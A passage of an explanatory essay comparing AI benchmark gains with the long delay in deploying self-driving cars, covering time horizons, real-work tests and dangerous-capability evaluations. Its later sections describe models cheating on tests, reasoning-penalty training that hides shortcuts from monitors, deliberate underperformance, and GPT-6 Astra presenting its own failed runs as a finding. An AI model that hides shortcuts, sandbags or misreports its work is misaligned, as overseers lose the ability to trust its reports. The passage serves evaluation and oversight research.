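The big companies also got more data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 freely downloadable models together accounted for 29.7%. To test the data's effect, they trained a model with different amounts of it. On a separate test with similar requests, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% with none of the site's data to 49.9% when the data made up 70% of the training mix. Its score on a broad test of academic knowledge did not improve, which suggests that it had mostly learned this audience's preferences rather than general skills.

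Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a smaller AI company with its own models on the site, so they also had an interest in the outcome. The site's operators disputed the researchers' estimate of how much private testing inflated the ratings. But the number of private versions doesn't depend on that estimate, and a reader who sees only the published rating can't correct for the versions a company discarded.

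### Whether the scores carry over to real work

Self-driving companies eventually had to take the driver out of the car. The closest equivalent for an AI model is to give it a job someone would otherwise pay a person to do and check whether the result is good enough to use.

The Remote Labor Index does this with 240 projects that paid freelancers had completed in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and judge whether a client would find it at least as good. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the index, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Nearly half of the failures were poor-quality work, and more than a third were incomplete.

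In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, or about 99 projects, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Luck can't explain the change, since the 95% ranges are roughly 1% to 5% for the first score and 35% to 48% for the second. Anthropic had an obvious interest in announcing this, but in its table it also reported only about 21% for its own Claude Opus 5.5, the same as for GPT-6 Astra.

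At a score of 41.3%, most of the projects still failed. A client who ordered ten would get about four good results and would have to check all ten to find them. The projects were also easier to hand over than much professional work. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the index and two similar tests. They expect progress on these tests to track real usefulness, but warn that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. A high score would therefore not mean that AI could take over a whole profession, where people also have to work out what the client wants and coordinate with colleagues.

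Epoch AI has given AI models tasks from its own employees' work, including planning research and designing graphics. Its staff grade the results against the requirements they would set for a person. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of the requirements on average in the October 2026 round. It stresses that a 65% score means the task was failed, because every piece of work would have been sent back for revision or thrown out. The models probably met the easier requirements first, so the remaining 35% may take more than a third of the effort.

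A month later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to identify the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a warning against letting a model grade itself. Two Claude models did match the level of a paid contractor in analyzing a data center.

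The 17-point gap shows that two models with the same index score can differ a lot in practice, but it's imprecise. Epoch grades a handful of tasks, and the October average covered five kinds of work. With so few results, one very bad one can pull the average down by 10 points or more. The tasks also come from a single organization, and the two models might rank in the opposite order at a law firm or an animation studio.

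Epoch's choice of tasks is another reason not to read too much into "none of six models". Epoch removed a simple task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and it now partly automates that step in its own work. The test therefore consists of tasks that AI can't yet do. Waymo's disengagement reports likewise covered only the driving its cars hadn't mastered, once the company had moved the rest into its public service. Epoch could keep reporting that no model meets its standard even as it hands one task after another to AI.

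Another approach is to measure how much time a model saves its users. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, so they worked roughly 1.8 times as fast.

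Random assignment makes this better evidence than a survey, since the more skilled participants couldn't all choose the newer model. But the trial was small and covered only one task. A program's running time is also easy to measure, so the model can quickly check whether an idea worked. The speed-up would probably be smaller on work where nobody can tell for weeks whether the result is any good. The trial also compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how either group would have done without one.

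These results suggest that benchmarks overstate how useful models are today. Maintainers would reject about half of the code that passes the tests, the best model fails most freelance projects, and Epoch's staff would not accept its work without changes. But models are also improving at practical work. The share of freelance projects completed to a professional standard rose sixteenfold in 13 months, and people in METR's trial got more done with a better model.

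A rising score is therefore good evidence that newer models are more useful, but poor evidence of how useful they are, and especially of when people will stop checking their work. A model that meets 65% of the requirements on every task saves its user some time but still needs supervision on all of them, while a model that meets every requirement on one task can take over that task. Average scores can rise for years with little visible effect, and then a modest further gain may make models good enough for employers to hand many tasks over to them.

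### A score of 99.9%, check by check

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it announced a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI used the score to declare that the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had begun. AGI is usually taken to mean AI that can do almost any mental work a person can.

ARC-AGI-3 counts a clearly defined event. A computer records whether the model completes each level of a game and how many actions it takes, so nobody has to judge whether an answer was good enough. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. The model had no instructions, but it worked out the rules of each game and wrote them down in a compact notation of its own, which is a real achievement.

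The exposure is much narrower than the claim, because all the tasks are small games with fixed rules, where every action gets an immediate response. ARC Prize used a set of games that it doesn't fully publish, which makes memorized answers less likely. The harness mattered a great deal, as the same model scored 62.7% on the standard one. OpenAI didn't get the higher score by using more computing. The run with the adapted harness was cheaper, at $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the standard run, perhaps because a model that remembers its reasoning doesn't have to repeat it.

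OpenAI had an interest in a high score, and it chose the higher of two figures for its launch. It could defend this choice because customers use the model with its memory intact. It could not hide the other figure, because ARC Prize had run both tests and published both results on the same day. Results should be published this way. Waymo's readers had much less to go on when the company alone decided which takeovers to report.

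The claim does not hold for real work. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8% on FrontierCode 2.0 and about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, and it met Epoch's standard on none of the October tasks. In one of those tasks, it ran an experiment on other AI models and set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. Although it had just learned dozens of unfamiliar games on its own, it did not detect this error. Hong and colleagues describe how it then presented the failed runs as an important finding about the models' abilities.

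The score does support the smaller claim that models have made very fast progress in learning the rules of a small, responsive world, and OpenAI could have said so without mentioning AGI. In March the best models could hardly play these games. Six months later, one played more efficiently than most people, at least with its memory intact. Even on the less favorable harness, scores rose from under 1% to 62.7%.

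## Judge whether AI will repeat the self-driving delay

Self-driving cars could travel long distances without help years before the public could hail one with no driver. AI models may be at the start of a similar delay, since they do impressive work but people still check most of it. How long people keep checking depends on how quickly models become reliable at long, difficult tasks. METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure that.

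### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take that person two hours. The model usually works several times faster than the person, so the two hours describe how hard the task is, not how long the model can run.

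Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the current procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and security to do each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. If METR has no reliable time, an expert usually estimates one.
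2. The model attempts each task about six times. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and reviewers look for runs that passed by cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's success rate from the length of the task.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve is logistic, which means it falls in an S shape from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

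success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Those two points give a β of about 0.8, and the curve predicts GPT-5 would succeed at 39% of four-hour tasks.

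METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. The people METR times are new to them, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

### The trend is firmer than the latest number

The longest horizon of any model doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, and it has grown faster since. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 50 minutes in late 2025 (AXRP, *47*, 2026, a podcast interview with METR's David Rein), and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. In November, METR published new results after adding much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models such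 as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take people about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

These numbers are consistent. At that pace, a 12-hour horizon would have grown to about 46 hours by September, seven months later, when GPT-6 Astra came out.

Any single time horizon is much less certain than the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. One reason is that METR had few long tasks. When METR (2026) introduced the version of the test behind that figure, it included 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of them, and the rest had estimated times. By METR's analysis, about a fifth of such estimates are off by more than a factor of four.

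METR (2026) also tried other reasonable ways of analyzing the same data. Leaving out publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the drop came from removing a few tasks of a kind the model is especially good at. Fitting a curve of a different shape lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

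METR warned in May 2026 that its test could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In a pre-release test a month later, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of the hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. The longer tasks added in November should help, but a figure of "about a work week" should still have wide error bars.

The doubling time is more reliable, because most of these errors shift every model's horizon in the same direction. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The main untested risk is that METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people. That would make the long tasks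 look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than measured.

Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the growth before 2025 therefore required little improvement. Growth since then has been on the harder part of the scale, so it is more impressive that it has not slowed.

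### Tesla's disengagements as a time horizon

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, compared its software results with other kinds of work, including driving. It found that horizons in science questions, math contests and programming were doubling every two to six months. Models that operate a computer by clicking on the screen had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter, but these were growing about as fast. Tesla's driver-assistance software improved far more slowly, doubling its horizon about every 20 months.

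The Tesla data came from a website that collects car owners' reports through surveys and two tracking apps. METR counted an hour of driving without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task. To get a 50% horizon, it multiplied the average time between disengagements by the natural logarithm of 2, which is 0.693. This assumes that a car is equally likely to fail in every minute. If the car averages *m* minutes between failures, its chance of getting through *t* minutes is e^(−*t*/*m*), which falls to one half when *t* is 0.693 × *m*.

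METR gave city and highway miles equal weight and assumed speeds of 30 and 60 miles per hour. One mile of each takes three minutes in total, so the average speed is 40 miles per hour. If a car goes 31 miles between disengagements of any kind, it drives for 46.5 minutes between them, which gives a 50% horizon of 32 minutes. If it goes 464 miles between critical disengagements, it drives for 11.6 hours between them, which gives a 50% horizon of about eight hours.

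This car's horizon is half an hour or a full working day, depending on which events count. Google's four figures for one fleet differed for the same reason. The two horizons could also grow at different rates, since Google's detected failures fell much faster than its safety takeovers. Owners choose where to use the software, and METR acknowledges that they may switch it on only where they expect it to work.

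METR's bigger concern was that Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla but doesn't publish the necessary data. California's disengagement reports allow a rough estimate. Waymo's miles per disengagement doubled about 0.9 times a year from 2015 to 2020, somewhat faster than Tesla's but still slower than anything METR found in software. The same conversion gives Waymo a horizon of 519 hours in 2020 and 333 hours in 2025, which would mean its cars got worse while its driverless service was growing rapidly. The conversion carries over every flaw in the disengagement figures.

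The two horizons also measure different things. METR says that solving 1,000 one-hour math problems is not a 1,000-hour task, because someone could split it into independent pieces. An eight-hour drive is similar, since the seventh hour isn't much harder than the first and the car needs to remember little of the earlier hours. A long driving horizon means that the car rarely makes mistakes at something it can already do, while a long software horizon also means that the model can do harder things. The slow growth of Tesla's horizon is therefore better evidence about how fast AI becomes reliable than about how fast it becomes capable.

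### What half the time means for 99% of the time

Few people would hand over a job to an assistant who fails at half of it. If a model were equally likely to go wrong in each minute of a task, one could work out its horizon at any success rate *p* from its 50% horizon *h*:

horizon at *p* = *h* × ln(1/*p*) / ln 2

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an AI agent's chance of success falls with task length in the same way that radioactive material decays over time, with the 50% horizon as the half-life. This makes sense if a long task is a chain of steps and one bad step ruins the whole. Under this model, an agent with a 10-hour horizon at 50% success would have a horizon of 3 hours 13 minutes at 80%, under nine minutes at 99%, and 52 seconds at 99.9%.

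METR's measured 80% horizons are shorter than this predicts.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, by half-life | 80% horizon, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 3 h 50 min | a little over 1 h |

Part of the gap comes from fitting a logistic curve, which flattens to account for models' occasional failures on very easy tasks. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The two horizons then differed by a factor of about 4.5, much closer to the half-life model's factor of three.

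The rest probably reflects how AI fails. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third and failed every time at another third. If each attempt were a coin toss, six attempts would all come out the same way on only about 3% of tasks. So GPT-5 could do some tasks and not others of the same length, rather than failing mainly through random lapses.

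If a model fails at random, every task carries the same risk, and a second try often helps. Retrying doesn't help when the model reliably fails particular tasks, but a user who learns which tasks it can do may be able to trust it with those long before its average success rate looks good. Waymo expanded its business in a similar way, one district at a time.

Nobody can say yet how far models are from 99% reliability. For a model with a 50% horizon of 10 hours, Ord's half-life model gives a 99% horizon of just under nine minutes, and a logistic curve with the slope METR found typical in 2025 gives three minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more short tasks, and a few faulty ones would spoil the result. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, for example, no model could reach 99%. When METR tested how well various curves predict results on tasks left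 out of the fit, a survival curve from the same family as Ord's did about as well as most of the logistic ones, so we can't tell from the data which is right.

### Karpathy's nines and Christiano's checks

Andrej Karpathy, a former Tesla engineer, argued in a 2025 interview that AI agents will take a long time to become dependable because self-driving cars did. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has its first "nine" of reliability, and by his account each further nine, to 99% and then 99.9%, takes about as much work as the last. The gap between demonstration and product was wide in driving because mistakes can do so much harm. He thinks production software has the same gap, since one bad line of code can expose the private data of millions of people.

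Karpathy's premise that every nine of reliability takes the same amount of work is compatible with very fast progress. If the work continues at a steady pace, failures fall by a factor of ten in each equal period, which is exponential improvement. Multiplying a horizon by ten takes 3.3 doublings, so each nine takes five and a half years at Tesla's 20 months per doubling, but one year at 3.6 months per doubling. Driving needed many nines and gained them slowly, and Karpathy's argument is persuasive only if software gains them slowly too.

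Paul Christiano, whose bets on self-driving cars failed, thinks most jobs require less constant vigilance than driving, where looking away for three seconds can kill someone. He also thinks that in most jobs someone can check the work before it does any harm. An analyst, for example, can usually correct a mistake the next day.

Even an unreliable model is worth using if checking its work takes much less time than doing the work. Suppose an agent succeeds at 46% of tasks that would take a person three hours. Its user spends half an hour checking each result and redoes the failures by hand. The average task then takes the user half an hour plus 54% of three hours, or about two hours and seven minutes, which saves nearly 30%. If checking takes more than about 83 minutes, the user loses time. Checking a self-driving car takes the whole trip, because the safety driver has to keep watching the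 road, so supervised self-driving saves a taxi company no labor.

The weakness in Christiano's argument is that checks miss problems. Automatic tests passed a lot of AI code that METR's maintainers would have rejected, and people who review good work all day can get careless, as safety drivers did. Some work also takes nearly as long to check as to do, and AI may be delayed there as it was in driving.

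### How agents do inside the AI companies

OpenAI has published the closest thing AI has to deployment data. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running models.

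A 46% success rate puts the agents' 50% horizon on this work at around two and a half hours. If OpenAI's researchers were using a model at least as good as GPT-6 Astra, METR's figure of about a work week is some 16 times as long. The gap is even wider at 80% success, where Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google for the same models. By his numbers, OpenAI's agents have an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes.

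Naam's ratios are less certain than they look, for two reasons. He inferred the benchmark horizons from the models' scores on Epoch's index because METR had not measured them all directly. Also, some tasks that researchers give agents may be impossible as described, an objection he discusses. If one task in five were impossible, even a perfect agent could not score above 80%, so its 80% horizon would not measure its skill. But it's hard to believe that impossible tasks account for a factor of 33. The gap probably also reflects that real research is messier than METR's tasks.

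OpenAI's figures for March and October allow a rough estimate of how fast the agents' horizon on real work grew. On METR's typical curve, the odds of success fall by a factor of 1.8 each time a task doubles in length. OpenAI's odds rose from 0.30 to 0.85, which implies that the horizon doubled 1.75 times in seven months, or once every four months. The half-life model gives one doubling every seven and a half months. By either estimate, the horizon grew at roughly the pace METR measured on its tests, and much faster than Tesla's.

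Naam reaches a gloomier conclusion from the same source. He finds that the horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Both conclusions could be true, since the 80% horizon depends heavily on lapses in short tasks, and those lapses may be harder to eliminate. The tasks may also have changed. As researchers come to trust an agent, they will probably give it harder work, which holds down its success rate just as San Francisco's streets held down Waymo's. OpenAI would help by repeating a fixed sample of tasks every few months.

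OpenAI's agents still needed human intervention at least once on more than half of their longest successful tasks, on which they worked for four to eight hours, according to Fortune (2026). This is equivalent to a disengagement rate, and METR's conversion can be reversed to estimate the average time between interventions. If half of all six-hour runs need help, that average is about 8.7 hours. As with self-driving cars, the number could improve because the agents get better or because people stop watching.

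Models do worst where nobody can write an automatic check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two judgment tasks from METR's November tests. In one, models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had seen a milder version of this in June, when Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model had solved before but chose poor measures of success to focus on in open-ended research. Hong likewise found that no model met Epoch's standard for its own employees.

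A plausible reason is that companies train models largely by trial and error on tasks a program can grade. They can't easily train models this way to choose a research direction, because it may take a year to find out whether the choice was good. Driving has had a similar problem, because the most important events are rare and a company can't safely practice them on the road.

### The record of AI forecasts

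Unlike the famous forecasts about self-driving cars, recent forecasts about AI have mostly been too late. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of these forecasts and found that the public and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most, but he expected models to score only 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

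Ajeya Cotra made a similar mistake with METR's own measure. In January 2026 she expected the longest 50% horizon to be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March she had joined METR and thought this forecast was much too conservative. If the reports of a work-week horizon are right, the longest horizon was near the top of her range months before the end of the year.

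The boldest forecasts, by contrast, have predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, predicted that progress would speed up enough for the 80% horizon to reach four hours by the end of that year, according to a commenter's reading of its graph in a reply to tdo. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 with an 80% horizon of little more than an hour. The commenter also correctly doubted that any model in 2025 would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon.

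Todd's result is strong evidence against the view that AI will stall soon. It's weaker evidence on whether AI will repeat the self-driving delay, because benchmark scores and time horizons measure what models can do under test conditions. Someone who predicted Waymo's disengagement rate in 2020 would also have concluded that the industry was ahead of schedule.

Revenue is the exception, since people pay for AI they find useful. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Cruise never earned much from rides. Customers are spending heavily on AI that still needs checking, which they never did on robotaxis with a safety driver. This spending supports Christiano's side of the argument more directly than any benchmark does.

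### How long the wait could be

The delay in self-driving was roughly the time it took cars to go from usually completing a trip to almost always completing it. For AI, a comparable delay is the time it takes to go from a 50% to a 99% success rate on tasks of a given length. Over that period, the horizon must double 6.1 times (a 69-fold increase) under the half-life model, or 7.7 times under METR's typical logistic curve.

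| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Wait, half-life model | Wait, logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | METR's tests, late 2026 | 1.8 years | 2.3 years |
| 7 months | METR's tests, 2019–2025 | 3.6 years | 4.5 years |
| 20 months | Tesla owners' reports | 10 years | 13 years |

The last row is close to what happened with self-driving cars. The first two rows give much shorter times, so AI could need all of Karpathy's nines and still reach them in a fraction of the time.

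If the same arithmetic holds for OpenAI's tasks of two to four hours, its agents will reach a 99% success rate between mid-2029 and late 2030. That projection rests on two data points from one company, so it shouldn't carry much weight. AI's trend could break, as Waymo's did in 2021, for instance if most of the remaining failures are errors of judgment that companies don't know how to train away. Progress could also speed up if AI takes over more of the research. METR thought in June that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

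The wait will also vary widely between jobs. People already use AI for work where they can check the result quickly and a failure only wastes time, as with much programming and data analysis. A 50% success rate is enough to be useful there. The self-driving delay is a better guide to work where mistakes do harm before anyone can catch them, such as operating a power grid or treating a patient in an emergency. For that work, models will probably need several more nines of reliability, and then the trust of a regulator. That trust doesn't grow as fast as AI capabilities, and Cruise's business failed because it lost that trust.

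## Track dangerous capabilities, where a low score is the costly mistake

Companies testing self-driving cars had reasons to make their figures look good, but an AI developer sometimes has a reason to want a low score. Some tests measure whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, break into computer networks or automate the work of developing the next model. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, developers' safety frameworks list in advance the capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards. A developer whose model reaches the threshold for one of these capabilities may have to tighten security, turn away customers or delay a release, but it can carry on as before if the score falls just short.

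Understating a danger is also a much worse error than overstating it. If a test overstates a danger, the developer pays for unnecessary safeguards and its customers wait longer for the model. If the test understates the danger, the model can reach the public without the safeguards it needs, and nobody can take it back once people have downloaded it. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, pointed out that commitments of this kind rely on accurate evaluations, and judged that evaluations were not on track to support them.

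Developers don't always want a low score on dangerous capabilities, because a frightening score can also advertise the model. In April 2026 Anthropic judged the hacking skills of its Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and gave the model only to selected organizations, so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts skeptics' suspicion that these skills were exaggerated. Readers therefore have to consider, for each score, whether the company was trying to impress customers or to stay under a limit.

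### Attempts, tools and time

A model can fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers did too little to elicit it. Elicitation includes giving the model good tools and enough computing time, preserving its notes between steps, and turning off the safeguards that make it refuse. A model that refuses to answer a question about pathogens scores zero even if it could have answered, and in that case someone who later finds a way around the refusal will get the answer. Elicitation matters even on harmless tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 70.3% to 100% with a different harness.

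The effect of repeated attempts is the easiest part of elicitation to calculate. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

| Success rate in one attempt | At least one success in 16 | At least one success in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 63% |
| 5% | 56% | 99% |
| 10% | 81% | over 99.9% |

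Published cybersecurity scores use different numbers of attempts. OpenAI counts a task on its simulated networks as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. Anthropic allows eight attempts on a test of breaking into digital contracts, and the UK's AI Security Institute mostly reports the average success rate for a single attempt. A single attempt is the right measure for a customer who wants reliable help, but an attacker can usually try again. Retrying helps less than the table suggests, because models often fail the same task every time.

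A score of zero can also mislead when there were few attempts. In one of the institute's simulated attacks, Mythos Preview reached the final goal in three of ten attempts, and every other model failed all ten. A model with a one-in-four chance of success on each attempt would still fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time. By the rule of three, testers would need about 300 straight failures to be 95% confident that the success rate was below 1%. The institute allowed 100 million tokens (word fragments) for each run in Epoch's comparison, so 300 runs at that limit would take up to 30 billion tokens for one scenario and one model.

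A test can also leave out a danger. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes significant improvement on multi-step attacks, but the researchers could not determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems, as Quinn reports. The test left that question open, though a hurried reader could take the result as good news.

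For biological weapons, the Frontier Model Forum describes a broader test in which novices simulate the main steps, some with access to a model and some without. The difference between the groups measures how much the model helps. This test is closer to the real danger than a biology exam, since a novice may mostly need help finding out why an experiment failed. But it is slow and expensive, and a developer that releases a model every couple of months may have replaced the tested model before the results arrive.

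### Was Claude Mythos Preview a leap?

Skeptics of Anthropic's claims pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview on several cybersecurity benchmarks, and that GPT-5.5's launch had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI combined about fifteen such benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

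Some of the scores the skeptics used came from an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Many of the first benchmarks were also nearly saturated, meaning both models scored close to the maximum, so the tests had no room to show a difference. Newer, harder tests showed the gap.

The highest possible score can be well below 100%. ExploitGym contains 898 real software flaws, and a model passes if it can use a flaw to run code of its choice. The benchmark's creators estimate that only 60–70% of the flaws allow this, so Epoch treated 65%, or about 584, as the maximum. A model that exploited 467 of them would score 52%, even though it had done 80% of what was possible. Understating a model's ability in this way makes a product look a little worse on a benchmark meant to help customers choose,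 but on a danger test it could keep a model under the threshold.

Epoch was much less sure that Mythos Preview was a leap at finding flaws, rather than exploiting known ones. No unsaturated benchmark measured this skill, so Epoch looked at the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organizations. It was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it, or 3.6 times as high, in May. But the count also depends on exposure, which here means how much the organizations searched, and Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for the search. If they had searched four times as much as before, the May increase would not show that the tool was any better.

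One case points toward a modest gain. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it worked better than the earlier tools. Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the newer model was probably better mainly because it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

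Both sides of the dispute were partly right, because "cyber capabilities" covered two skills, and the evidence about each was very different. A threshold that used the same phrase would likely lead to the same argument when the company had to decide whether to release the model.

### Training that hides the warning signs

A model may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Training may have left it sensitive to cues that distinguish the two, or rewarded it for behavior that only looked good to a grader. Evaluators therefore look for signs of deliberate underperformance. In its tests of GPT-5 before release, METR used AI to review the reasoning that the model wrote out while working. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review helped METR judge that GPT-5 was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming, and also turned up many cases of cheating.

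That check works only as long as the written reasoning reflects what the model does, and a developer could weaken that connection by accident. Suppose that in 1,000 tasks a model takes 100 shortcuts, which are ways of getting a good grade without doing the task properly, and discusses 90 of them in its reasoning. Its developer then trains it with a penalty for shortcuts but mistakenly applies the penalty to the written reasoning as well. In the next 1,000 tasks, the model takes 60 shortcuts and discusses only 30.

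The number of shortcuts would have fallen by 40%, but someone who monitored only the reasoning would think it had fallen by two-thirds, because they would miss the hidden shortcuts, which would have tripled from 10 to 30. It would be safer to penalize only what the model does and leave its reasoning ungraded.

A manager who presses safety drivers not to intervene creates much the same problem. Takeovers are warnings of faults in the car, and the pressure makes them less frequent without making the car any safer. In both cases, the figure improves fastest when someone penalizes the warnings instead of the faults behind them.

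The two cases differ in who gives the warning. A safety driver is separate from the car, knows about the pressure, and can complain to a colleague or testify afterwards. If the manager eases the pressure, the driver can go back to intervening as before. A language model produces both the behavior and the explanation of it. The penalty changes the model itself, so removing it later won't necessarily make the explanations as revealing as they were. On the other hand, a hesitant driver is an immediate danger because nobody else can stop the car. A model's failure to mention a shortcut does no harm by itself, and engineers can still find the shortcut by examining what the model did, though this takes more work than reading its explanation.

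### What Anthropic let METR publish

Developers also hold evidence that outsiders never see, which is especially important for testing how much AI is speeding up AI development. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, it applies when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI's contribution could plausibly explain the increase.

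In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the company was less confident in a private version. There it put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one indicator in it implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

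METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold by then. The review came out in November, almost four months after the date the report covered.

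METR had also done a much larger investigation. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its researchers about fifteen times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not test the unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times the old rate, and they guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

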